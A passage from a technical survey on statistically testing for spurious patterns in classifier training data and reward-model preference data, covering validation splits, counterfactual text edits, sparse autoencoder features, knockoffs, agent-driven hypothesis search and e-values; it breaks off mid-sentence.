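Testing 172 rules against three labels takes 516 tests. On the discovery set, the pipeline applies a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% and requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The paper reports 0.00399 as the largest p-value that passed the correction, which implies that a little over 40 combinations of rule and label passed. The pipeline then tests these again on the validation set.

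The second test removes nearly all chance findings. Among 40 combinations that pass the correction, about two would be false on average. Each of those has a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction, so the expected number of false findings that pass both tests is about 0.05.

The rule that patterns discovered in text need to be tested on fresh data comes from political science. Egami, Fong and colleagues proposed it in a 2018 preprint of *How to make causal inferences using texts* (2022), though they note that sample splitting has a long history in machine learning. Their two reasons were overfitting and the fact that an analyst who builds categories from the data would have built different ones from different data.

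They illustrate this with an experiment on four people, two of whom receive a treatment. Treated people talk about candidates' morals or political polarization, and untreated people talk about taxes or immigration. Depending on who is treated, the analyst sees either two or all four of these topics and creates categories for those topics. Estimates from different runs then measure different things, so the method has no meaningful average accuracy.

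Egami and colleagues therefore recommend developing the categories on one part of the data and finalizing them before looking at the other part, the test set. They split the data evenly by default, despite the loss of precision. They also insist that the analyst use the test set only once, for estimation.

UNMASK departs from this in two ways. First, it shows GPT-4o all 5,000 examples before the split, which does little harm because the labels are left out. Second, and more importantly, it ranks the surviving patterns by a score calculated from the validation set and keeps the top ten, which brings back the winner's curse.

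The top-ranked pattern combines a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis, and has an odds ratio of 10. The published rates imply that only about six validation examples fit it, five of them contradictions. The odds ratio's approximate 95% confidence interval is 1.2 to 86. A third set of examples, not used for the ranking, would give a fairer estimate.

### Removing the pattern from the text

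A pattern can be real in the training data without affecting the trained model. To find out, Ravuru and Srivastava make counterfactual edits:

1. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label.
2. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone.
3. Qwen3-32B labels the edited example without seeing the intended label. If its answer differs, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
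4. The classifier scores the original and the edited example.

The result is the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the pattern:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original text})$$

The pipeline counts the classifier as using the pattern if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. In a test on BERT, an older language model often used for classification, removing negation words from 421 examples lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by about 8 points.

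A human reviewer examined 100 edits that had passed the checks and found that 98 had removed the pattern and 94 had kept the correct label. Five of the six label failures were among the 50 edits from MNLI, a failure rate of 10%. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral example, and the classifier correctly lowered its contradiction probability by 50 points for those edits, the average would fall by 5 points. That would be enough to pass the threshold even if the classifier used no shortcut. Most of the failures were milder, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

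An edit can also remove too little. In one example from the paper, the hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. GPT-4o changed this to the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The rule's word list includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the edit counted as removing the negation. If many edits were like this, the 8-point drop would understate how much BERT relies on negation.

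The same edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, as the pipeline does by default when patterns occur together. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the change in probability is therefore only an upper limit on the effect of any single pattern.

### What the classifiers used

The tests confirmed nine of the ten MNLI patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training. The nine patterns represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, since three measure how many words the sentences share, five involve negation or words like "always", and one compares the sentences' lengths.

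The three patterns that only BERT used are the best evidence that a model need not learn a pattern in its training data. Both models learned from the same dataset, and the researchers tested them on the same edits. One pattern requires a word such as "is" or "was" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Removing it from 78 examples lowered BERT's contradiction probability by about 7 points but had almost no effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91). If the edits had removed the contradictions themselves, RoBERTa's contradiction probability should have fallen too. The evidence on the other two patterns is weaker, with p-values of 0.10 and 0.17 for RoBERTa on 75 and 47 examples.

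The top-ranked pattern failed the test for both models, but the test was too small to show whether they use it. Only 27 edited examples were available, and the estimated drop of 7.4 points was about as large as the drops for some of the confirmed patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 34%, and it would be about 15% at the pipeline's own threshold of 0.01. They still cite the result as proof that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern.

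Sentiment classification served as a negative control. On two datasets of film reviews, the pipeline found 20 patterns, mostly lists of words such as "excellent" or "awful". Thirteen occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them by the pipeline's criteria. The average changes were below 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect.

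The edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, which limits what the result shows. An edited positive review still contained other signs of approval, so BERT may well rely on positive words in general without depending on any particular list of them.

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels, the pipeline confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Several were mentions of race or religion, which should not make a comment toxic. But the largest effect, a drop of about 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". If "awful" is a legitimate sign of a negative review, then "idiot" seems to be a legitimate sign of a toxic comment rather than a spurious one.

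### Refusals in RewardBench 2

Whether a pattern is spurious matters more with preference data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran discovery and validation on the six parts of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They did not run the causal stage, so the results describe the benchmark and can't show what any reward model has learned.

| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
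| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected responses | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen responses | 161 |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen responses | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown headers | Chosen responses | 2.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None | – | – |
| Ties | 195 | Names of Harry Potter houses | Chosen responses | 3.6 |

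The counts include many near-duplicates. For example, "more than 300 words" and "more than 350 words" are separate patterns in Focus.

In the instruction-following subset, none of the 95 candidates passed. Ravuru and Srivastava say that this subset may have no superficial patterns, or may have patterns that their rules can't express. The test may also have had too little power.

The paper's main text attributes the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals in general. In its detailed results, however, that figure is for refusal phrases responding to prompts about personal information, and the odds ratio for apologetic words alone is 25.5.

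The exact odds ratio of 161 means little, because only chosen responses fitted the pattern, which makes the ordinary odds ratio infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to every cell of the table. If 22 of 135 chosen responses and none of 405 rejected ones fitted the pattern, this would give 161, while adding 0.1 would give about 790. The association is clearly strong, but we can't tell how strong from the available data.

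Calling the pattern spurious requires a view about what the reward model should do. If a user asks for a stranger's home address, most developers want the model to refuse, so a reward model that favours refusals here may be working as intended. But the same statistics would also fit a reward model that favours the word "sorry" whether or not a refusal is appropriate.

Counterfactual edits could help show whether the reward model is responding to the apology or the refusal. One edit would delete the apology and keep the refusal, and another would keep the apology but provide the address. If the score hardly changes after the first edit and falls sharply after the second, the reward model is responding to the refusal. Someone still has to decide which requests a model should refuse.

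### What a random split can't detect

The Harry Potter pattern shows how a finding can replicate without being general. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to noise from a particular topic, yet it passed the test on held-out data. Questions in the Ties subset have several correct answers, so a question about the Hogwarts houses would have several chosen responses that each name a house. A random split would probably put some of these responses in each part of the data. The paper describes balancing the split by label but doesn't mention keeping responses to the same prompt together.

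Shared annotators cause the same problem. Suppose 20 annotators each label 50 pairs in which exactly one response contains an emoji. Across all the people the developer could have hired, the response with the emoji wins 50% of the time on average, but this rate varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the 20 happen to like emojis more than average, responses with emojis will tend to win in both halves of the data.

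The table shows how often this false pattern would pass a second test in the same direction after passing the first. Each test uses half of the pairs and a significance threshold of 0.05.

| Split | Test | Chance that the false pattern replicates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Treats every pair as independent | 30% |
| By annotator | Treats every pair as independent | 13% |
| By annotator | Uses one average per annotator | 2.5% |

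Splitting by annotator solves only part of the problem, because ten new annotators can also have unusual tastes. The test has to treat the ten annotators, not their 500 labels, as the independent observations.

Splitting by prompt works the same way. If several annotators label the same prompts, the analyst can randomly assign both annotators and prompts to halves, and drop any pair whose annotator and prompt are in different halves. This discards about half the data, so it is practical only for large datasets.

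Splitting the data cannot remove a confounder that affects all of it. If the model that uses the most emojis also writes the best answers, answers with emojis will still win with new prompts and new annotators. According to Egami and colleagues, this problem is ruled out if the other features of the text either are unrelated to the one under study or have no effect on people's choices. Randomly assigning whole texts to readers does not guarantee either condition. The conditions come from Fong and Grimmer, who compare them to the assumptions that observational studies need to rule out omitted-variable bias.

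Newly collected data can help if the collection procedure changes, since repeating it exactly would mostly reproduce its confounders. Having new annotators judge the same pairs would show whether the pattern depends on the original annotators. Collecting new responses from different models could remove the correlation between emojis and quality.

Egami and colleagues also plan for repeated experiments, each informing the next. When the texts come from a different setting, they suggest checking whether the effect has the same sign, since the measure may have to change and the effect sizes may not be comparable. Even the sign may differ for a good reason, as with the preferences that reversed between LMArena and other datasets.

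### Edits that change too much

Counterfactual edits can deal with confounders that remain after splitting, provided the edits change only the intended feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to explain reward model scores. It trains a language model to read two responses and propose "mechanisms" that might explain why one scored higher, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

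To test a mechanism, a second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The mechanism passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. He et al. train the explainer on these results, so it learns to propose mechanisms that pass.

After training, between 38% and 48% of mechanisms passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o without this training, the figure was 35% to 38%. An older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes reached 19% to 23%.

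These rates need a baseline because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, 25% of mechanisms would pass both tests by chance. The actual baseline could be higher, since careless editing tends to make a good response worse and a bad one better. The older method's low scores suggest that passing is not that easy, but the paper doesn't report how often edits for an unrelated mechanism would pass.

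Some of the edits change more than the mechanism. For example, one prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response is muddled about whether cattle have wings. The edit that was supposed to put the answer first adds "No—cattle cannot fly". The reward rises from 0.3 to 3.0, but the response now also gives a clear, correct answer, even though the editing model was told not to fix mistakes.

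The opposite edit, which moves the correct answer in the higher-scoring response to a later sentence, is cleaner and lowers the reward by only 1.3. In another example, the mechanism is asking the user which type of wave they mean. Adding this question raises the reward by 2.5, but the edit also removes an irrelevant question about the moon. Deleting a similar request from the higher-scoring response lowers the reward by 0.3. A large gap between the two directions is a good reason to read the examples, though it doesn't prove that an edit is bad, since the responses differ.

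Automated quality checks may miss these problems. Two language models gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary, but one of them had also written the edits.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for some unwanted changes by editing twice. Let $y$ be a response with the feature, $y_0$ a rewrite without it, and $y_{01}$ a second rewrite that puts the feature back. The usual estimate of the feature's effect on the reward $R$ is $R(y) - R(y_0)$. RATE uses

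$$R(y_{01}) - R(y_0)$$

Both of these texts have been through the rewriting model, so habits such as fixing typos affect them equally and cancel out.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should have no effect on the reward: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. In one example, the original review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Changing the opening back left the score at −5.6. The usual single-edit estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives an effect of −2.0, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives the correct answer, zero. Across the dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, but the single-edit estimate grew more wrong as the typos increased.

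The proof that RATE works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the edit, and that their effect on the reward is separate from the feature's effect. Fixing typos probably meets the first condition. The cattle edit doesn't, because the editing model inserted the correct answer only when it was adding directness, so RATE would not reliably remove that error.

Ordinary code can make the edit when the feature is simple. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules in *DynaCF* to alter features such as formatting and stock phrases, then measure how much the reward model's preference changes. They admit that their edits sometimes remove useful content or leave part of the feature behind. Deleting an emoji is a very safe edit, but turning a refusal into an answer necessarily changes most of the response.

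He and colleagues also partly address which patterns are spurious. When searching for biases, they keep a mechanism only if it passes both edits on a pair where the reward model disagreed with human annotators. This test uses human preferences as the standard, so it works only if the annotators were right. On LMArena, where users voted against refusing harmful requests, the test could flag a reward model's preference for safe answers as a bias.

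They then trained the reward models on examples designed to counter the biases they found. For one model, accuracy on a benchmark of misleading responses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases accounted for only about 2.5 points of the gain.

All of these experiments measure how a model reacts to an edit, not why annotators chose as they did.

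## Testing thousands of dictionary features at once

An analyst can realistically edit a few dozen features out of a set of responses, but a general-purpose sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands. The one Enkhbayar tested has 32,768. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a public collection of autoencoders with about 16,000 features for each of a model's 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. Analysts therefore have to use statistical tests to narrow the features to a shortlist before editing, often with fewer texts than features.

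WIMHF learns its 32 features from the preference dataset itself, so it needs many pairs and can miss rare patterns. A general-purpose dictionary has already been trained on a large body of other text, so it works on a few hundred texts, and its thousands of features leave room for rare patterns. But testing that many features makes the multiple-testing problem much harder.

### Why correlated features cause trouble

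Many features in a dictionary overlap, so one cheerful response may activate several of them. With thousands of features, some positively and others negatively correlated, an analyst has no good way to show that the data meet the conditions for the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee.

Correlation also makes the guarantee less useful where it holds. Suppose a tool tests 1,000 features at a false discovery rate of 5%, and 50 of them have effects so strong that the tests always detect them. If the other 950 features are null and independent, the tool will report two or three false findings on average. If those 950 are exact copies of each other, it will report no false findings 95% of the time and all 950 the other 5%. The false discovery rate is 4.75% in both cases because it averages over every dataset the analyst might have drawn, but the analyst has only one dataset, which could be one that produces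 950 false findings.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction controls the FDR under any dependence. It runs Benjamini-Hochberg with the target rate divided by

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m} \approx \ln m + 0.58$$

where $m$ is the number of tests. For 32,000 tests the sum is about 11, so a 5% target becomes 0.46%. For WIMHF's 32 features it is about 4.

With a large dictionary, Benjamini-Yekutieli can keep fewer features than Bonferroni. Its threshold for the feature at rank $c$ is about $c/11$ times Bonferroni's, so it is more lenient only if it keeps at least 11 features. If it keeps fewer, Bonferroni would keep all of them too, and Bonferroni controls the stricter error rate, also under any dependence between the tests.

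Both corrections allow for the worst possible dependence among the features. An analyst can do better by estimating the actual dependence or by imitating it with artificial features.

### Allowing a few false findings

Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) estimates the dependence. The method, which Carlson revised in November 2026, is meant for texts such as survey answers in economics. A language model from Google's Gemma family, fitted with a public, pretrained autoencoder, processes each text. The program records 1 for each feature that is active anywhere in the text and 0 for each of the others. It then tests whether each feature is more common in one group of texts than in another.

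Carlson controls the k-FWER, the probability of making $k$ or more false findings. With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary familywise error rate. With $k = 5$ and a 5% limit, the list has at least a 95% chance of containing four or fewer false findings. Unlike an FDR, this limits how often a list contains many false findings.

Tolerating four false findings adds a lot of power. If a dictionary had 5,420 independent features, each would need a z-score of about 4.43 to pass with $k = 1$ but only 3.57 with $k = 5$.

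Since real features are correlated, Carlson finds the cutoff by resampling. Let $X_{ij}$ be what text $i$ contributes to the estimated effect of feature $j$, and $\bar X_j$ the average over all $n$ texts. The program draws one random number $\xi_i$ for each text from a standard normal distribution and computes

$$S_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \,(X_{ij} - \bar X_j)$$

Subtracting the average removes any real effect, so $S_j$ shows what chance alone could produce. The same $\xi_i$ multiplies every feature of a text, so features that tend to appear in the same texts rise and fall together in the simulated results. The program divides each $S_j$ by its estimated standard deviation, records the fifth-largest absolute value, and repeats the process many times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the cutoff for $k = 5$. In the full version, later rounds can lower the cutoff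 for the remaining features.

Correlation affects the two cutoffs in opposite ways. If the 5,420 features were 1,084 sets of five identical copies, the cutoff for $k = 1$ would fall from 4.43 to 4.07, because there would be fewer separate chances for a fluke. The cutoff for $k = 5$ would rise from 3.57 to 4.07, because a single fluke would produce five false findings.

Carlson reanalysed four randomised experiments in which participants had written something.

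| What the experiment varied | Texts | Features tested | Findings, k = 1 | Findings, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| A news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| A tweet about police funding | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Access to ChatGPT for writing an email | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, some participants read an explanation blaming inflation on pent-up demand. The original researchers hand-coded the explanations these participants gave the next day and found that mentions of pent-up demand had risen by 37.8 percentage points. Carlson's tests found a rise of nearly the same size in a feature described as "words like 'consumer,' 'demand,' 'spending'". They also found fewer references to the war in Ukraine and more to greed, which the hand-coded results had not shown. Recovering the known effect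 without prompting is good evidence that the method can find large effects. Allowing for correlation added only nine findings to the 97 that a Bonferroni correction gave on the same data, and most of the extra power came from raising $k$.

The guarantee is more useful for a long list. Four false findings would be 2.5% of the 162 in the first experiment but 27% of the 15 in the police experiment, and a list of four could be entirely false. Carlson therefore also gives a way to limit the share of false findings. It starts with the list for $k = 5$ and adds the next strongest features while the worst-case share of false findings stays within the limit. With a limit of 10%, the first experiment's list could grow to 175 findings, of which at most 17 would be false with 95% probability. The police experiment's list would have to be empty, since four out of 15 exceeds the limit.

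A count of features also overstates the number of patterns, because several features can respond to the same one. In the police experiment, the tweet showed whether its supposed writer had read a newspaper article before joining a campaign, and all five findings for $k = 1$ concern articles or cited sources. In the email experiment, three of the features respond to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well".

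Carlson's proofs apply in the limit of large samples, with $k$ small. In simulations based on the first experiment, with no real effects, the error rate exceeded its target only with $k = 1$ and 150 texts, the smallest sample Carlson tried. The email experiment has even fewer texts (138), so its 46 findings for $k = 1$ need more caution than the rest.

### What a fixed dictionary prevents

A pretrained dictionary fixes the set of features before the analyst looks for patterns, whereas researchers who code answers by hand can invent a category after noticing one. The analyst can therefore test for associations without setting data aside, as with WIMHF, and knows how many features the correction for multiple testing has to cover.

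The analyst still chooses the dictionary, the model layer, the rule for turning activations into ones and zeros, and $k$. Carlson argues that trying several autoencoders until one gives the desired result is unlikely to work, since different autoencoders learn partly similar features. Carlson also points out that the analyst can easily register the choices in advance. For $k$, Carlson recommends fixing a value beforehand or reporting the results for a few values together.

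Carlson's own analyses show why registration is useful. In an analysis of survey answers about what causes inflation, Carlson first removed the half of the dictionary's features that were most often active in the autoencoder's training texts, to avoid a list full of common grammatical features. Other cut-offs would also have been reasonable, and Carlson says that such a choice would ideally be registered. The analysis found that over a third of the answers expressed uncertainty, which the original keyword coding had not measured.

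Each feature in the fixed dictionary still has to be interpreted. Carlson has Claude Sonnet describe a feature from the ten texts that activate it most strongly. A second model reads texts from the 10–20% of the data that Carlson held out for this purpose and judges whether each fits the description. Carlson counts a feature as well interpreted if these judgments match the feature's activity more than 75% of the time.

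For rare features, this standard is too easy to meet. If a feature is active in 5% of texts, a description that fits no texts at all is 95% accurate. Precision (the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature) and recall (the share of activating texts that fit the description) would show this problem. Carlson defines both but reports accuracy. The held-out samples are also small. The email experiment held out only about 35 texts, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

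The tests would transfer easily to preference data. For each pair, $X_{ij}$ would be 1 if only the chosen response had the feature, −1 if only the rejected one did, and 0 otherwise. The emoji in the rice example would score 1. Drawing one $\xi$ for each annotator instead of each pair would account for annotators with unusual tastes, if there were enough annotators.

However, the same test on preference data would support weaker conclusions. Carlson's experiments randomly assigned participants to read an explanation or use ChatGPT, so a difference in their texts is an effect of that assignment. Emojis are not randomly assigned to responses, so the test can establish only an association.

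### Decoy features

Enkhbayar's experiment uses knockoffs, a method that imitates the dependence between features. Carlson decided against knockoffs because they require assumptions about how the features are distributed.

A knockoff is an artificial decoy for a real feature. Valid knockoffs must meet two conditions. First, swapping any of the real features with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all the features and decoys unchanged. A decoy for the emoji feature must therefore have the same correlation with exclamation marks as the real feature does. Second, the decoys must carry no information about the labels beyond what the real features carry. An analyst can ensure this by building the decoys without looking at the labels.

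The analyst then fits one regression to the real features and the decoys together, and compares the size of each feature's coefficient with its decoy's:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to the others, it is interchangeable with its decoy, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features that lose to their decoys by a given margin is therefore an estimate of how many useless features win by that margin. The knockoff+ rule builds its threshold on this estimate. Let $\text{wins}(t)$ be the number of features that beat their decoys by at least $t$, and $\text{losses}(t)$ the number that lose by at least $t$. The threshold $\tau$ is the smallest margin $t$ for which

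$$\frac{1 + \text{losses}(t)}{\text{wins}(t)} \le q$$

The analyst keeps every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, and the FDR is at most $q$ no matter how the features are correlated. The extra 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee exact in finite samples. It also means that with $q = 0.1$ the method reports either at least ten features or none, so it would return nothing for a dataset with only five real patterns.

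Enkhbayar applied the method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The features came from one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activity and dropped the other 32,256, because the method as implemented needs more examples than features. At $q = 0.1$ the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed.

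The rule allows 129 features only if at most 11 lost to their decoys by the same margin. That contrast is the main evidence that many of the 129 carry information about sentiment. Enkhbayar also reports a standardised difference (Cohen's $d$) of 1.79 between the scores of selected and rejected features, but any selection by score creates such a gap. Taking the top quarter of pure normal noise gives about 2.7 by the same formula. The regression's 77.4% accuracy on its own training sentences is also weak evidence, because a linear classifier with 1,024 inputs and no penalty could fit about 72% of 4,096 random labels, although the penalty that Enkhbayar used would lower this figure.

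Two of the paper's interpretations go too far. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the 10% is an average over repeated studies, and the share in this study could be higher. Enkhbayar also describes the features that lost badly to their decoys as misleading patterns. But useless features lose to their decoys by chance about half the time, and the method depends on this.

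### Decoys for features that are usually zero

The exact guarantee requires the true distribution of the features. Enkhbayar draws the decoys from a normal distribution with the same means and approximately the same covariances. Enkhbayar acknowledges this approximation in the abstract, but claims in the list of contributions that the method does not assume normality.

SAE features are far from normally distributed. The feature with the third-highest score was active in only 5.2% of sentences and zero in the rest. A decoy drawn from a normal distribution is almost never exactly zero, so the two are easy to tell apart. The swapping condition therefore fails, and the proof no longer applies.

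It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Matching the covariances may be good enough if the labels depend on the features additively, but it can fail when they depend on combinations. Suppose one feature responds to "not", a second to "good" and a third to the phrase "not good", and a sentence is negative when the first two occur together. The third feature adds almost no information about the label once the first two are known, so it should count as null. But the regression can't represent the combination, so it gives the third feature a large coefficient. A valid decoy would be active in mostly the same sentences and would get the larger coefficient about half the time. With a decoy that matches only the covariances, the real feature would usually get the larger coefficient and appear as a false discovery.

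Enkhbayar's method makes every decoy differ from its original by the same amount, and one pair of nearly identical features is enough to make that amount tiny. All the decoys then closely resemble their originals, which makes even real features hard to detect. The paper doesn't report how similar the decoys were to their originals. It also uses a single random seed, and another draw of decoys would produce a somewhat different list of selected features.

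With preference data, a developer can improve the approximation. The distribution of the features doesn't involve labels, so the developer can estimate it from as many unlabelled responses as a model can generate. The developer could then build decoys that are zero as often as the real features and active in similar combinations. To check the method, the developer could invent labels that depend on a few known features, run the method on them, and count the false findings.

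### How correlated features share credit

Carlson's tests are marginal, meaning they examine each feature without regard to the others. Knockoffs test whether a feature helps predict the label once all the other features in the analysis are known, which is called conditional association. The two kinds of test can disagree even with unlimited data.

In a simple linear model, suppose two standardised features have a correlation of $\rho$ and contribute $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to people's choices. The marginal slope of the first feature is

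$$b_1 = \beta_1 + \rho\,\beta_2$$

Suppose people like emojis ($\beta_2 = 0.2$) and don't care about exclamation marks ($\beta_1 = 0$), and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. Exclamation marks then have a marginal slope of 0.1, and a large enough dataset will show a statistically significant preference for them. A conditional test, which controls for emojis, would correctly leave exclamation marks out.

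A marginal test can also miss a real preference. If people like extra tips ($\beta_1 = 0.1$) but dislike length ($\beta_2 = -0.2$), and the two are correlated at 0.5, the marginal slope for tips is zero.

Conditional tests have trouble with near-duplicates, which are common because a large dictionary can split one concept into several features. If two such features each have a z-score of $z$ on their own, then in a joint regression each has a z-score of roughly

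$$z\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

If two emoji features have a correlation of 0.95, testing each one conditional on the other lowers a z-score of 6 to about 1. The emoji preference is as strong as before, but neither feature adds much information beyond the other, so a conditional test may reject both. The 383 features that Enkhbayar's test rejected therefore can't all be dismissed as noise.

One solution is to test groups of related features together. *Split Group Knockoffs* extends the method to groups, with a guarantee on the share of false groups. In one of the paper's experiments, an audit of language model behaviour, disagreement between models was concentrated in subjects that demand more complex reasoning. For preference data, an analyst could put all the emoji features in one group and test whether the group adds anything.

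A marginal test is better for listing what a reward model might pick up, because the model can learn from any feature that predicts choices, including one that is only correlated with the real cause. A conditional test is better for choosing which features to edit first, because it removes some of these correlated features. The table compares the two methods as an analyst might apply them to preference data.

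| | Bootstrap with k = 5 | Knockoffs with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question about each feature | Is it more common in chosen or rejected responses? | Does it help predict the choice once the other features are known? |
| Guarantee | At least a 95% chance of four or fewer false findings | An average false share of at most 10% over repeated studies |
| Main requirement | Many independent observations | An accurate model of the features' distribution |
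| Shortest possible list | One feature | Ten features |

Neither guarantee covers descriptions of the features. Enkhbayar identifies the features only by number, so an analyst who adds descriptions has to test their fidelity separately.

### From association to intervention

A conditional test accounts only for the features in the regression, so it doesn't establish causation. If the cause of a preference is one of the 32,256 features that a filter like Enkhbayar's drops, or isn't in the dictionary, a feature that is merely correlated with it can pass the test. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can show which one matters.

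*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines this gap inside language models. In one example, a model has two internal values that are always equal, but its output depends only on the second. A regression on the first value predicts that increasing it will change the output, but changing that value alone has no effect.

They measured the gap in four models, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They selected features by their association with the model's answers, using a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. To estimate the effect of nudging each feature, they used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small internal changes. For the typical feature, this effect was only 3–5% of what a regression on the same feature predicted. In a related set of features chosen for their large regression coefficients, the gradient estimates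 closely matched the measured effects of small changes.

Guo and colleagues also switched off single features. When this affected the output, the gradient predicted the direction correctly 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for the regression. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regression, which used only the last position in the text and often predicted no change, an answer they counted as wrong. Even so, the strength of an association predicted poorly what an intervention would do.

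A developer could run the same check on a reward model that has an autoencoder attached, since one gradient calculation per response gives estimates for all the features. Those estimates would help the developer choose which features to test with text edits, which take more work. Developers can't compute gradients for annotators, so they still have to show annotators edited responses to find out what caused their choices.

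## Agents that choose each hypothesis after seeing earlier results

A language model agent chooses each hypothesis after reading the results of earlier tests, rather than working through a fixed dictionary of features. The data therefore influence which hypotheses it tests as well as which ones pass.

Choosing each hypothesis after seeing earlier results can improve a search. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, which uses two agents to find patterns in texts and images. One agent proposes a hypothesis, and the other tests it and returns the p-value, the effect size and advice on refining it. The first agent then revises the hypothesis, and the second tests the revision on the same data.

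The older tool HypotheSAEs reported that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker in speeches from the US Congress. ExperiGen found the same association, then checked whether it depended on which party held the majority. Most uses of the phrase come from the majority party, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The association disappeared when ExperiGen controlled for the session, and it reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority.

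ExperiGen's correction for multiple testing is less convincing. It divides the significance threshold by the number of revision steps, which would be valid if the agent had chosen all its revisions before the first test. Sengupta and colleagues report a false discovery rate below 5%, but they define it as the share of accepted hypotheses that expert reviewers rejected, and a chance finding can look plausible to an expert. They also test the hypotheses on held-out data, which protects better against chance findings.

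### Why counting the tests isn't enough

Suppose an agent tests 20 features of responses against the same preference labels, and annotators care about none of them. By chance, each feature will seem slightly popular or slightly unpopular. The agent then proposes a 21st hypothesis: annotators like responses that have the popular features and lack the unpopular ones. If the features are independent and the agent weights them equally, this false hypothesis will have an average z-score of about 3.6 on the same labels, and it will pass a Bonferroni correction for 21 tests about 80% of the time.

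The correction fails because it counts only the tests that the agent ran. The first 20 results could have been any of about a million ($2^{20}$) combinations of popular and unpopular, each leading to a different final hypothesis, and the agent tested the one that fitted the labels best. Correcting for all million hypotheses would be valid, but an agent that reads exact p-values and effect sizes can react to them in too many ways to count.

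Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, call this problem adaptive dependence. Standard corrections can account for picking the best of several candidates and for testing over many rounds, but they assume the candidates were written without using the evaluation data.

Choosing analyses after seeing results produces more false effects when the agent has more freedom. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, gave 11 language models data in which a randomly assigned treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to change which background variables it adjusted for, and saw the estimated effect each time. The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of experiments, compared with 7.5% for their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results. Because the first analyses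 already exceeded the intended 5%, the search accounts for only part of the excess. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested had much more freedom and reported false effects far more often.

### E-values

Ideally, an agent could decide whether to gather more data after looking at the results so far, but ordinary p-values aren't valid when it does this. Suppose there is no effect, and an analyst tests for one after each of ten equal batches of data, stopping as soon as the p-value for all the data so far is below 0.05. The false positive rate is then about 19% instead of 5%.

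An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose an analyst bets that responses with emojis win more than half the time. Each win multiplies the money by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. If emojis make no difference, the average multiplier is 1, so the analyst can't expect a profit. With 61 wins in 100 pairs, the $1 becomes

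$$1.2^{61} \times 0.8^{39} \approx 11.2$$

This is an e-value of 11.2. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks the results and whenever they stop.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, use e-values to control errors in an agent's search. They start from p-values and convert them with a formula called a calibrator:

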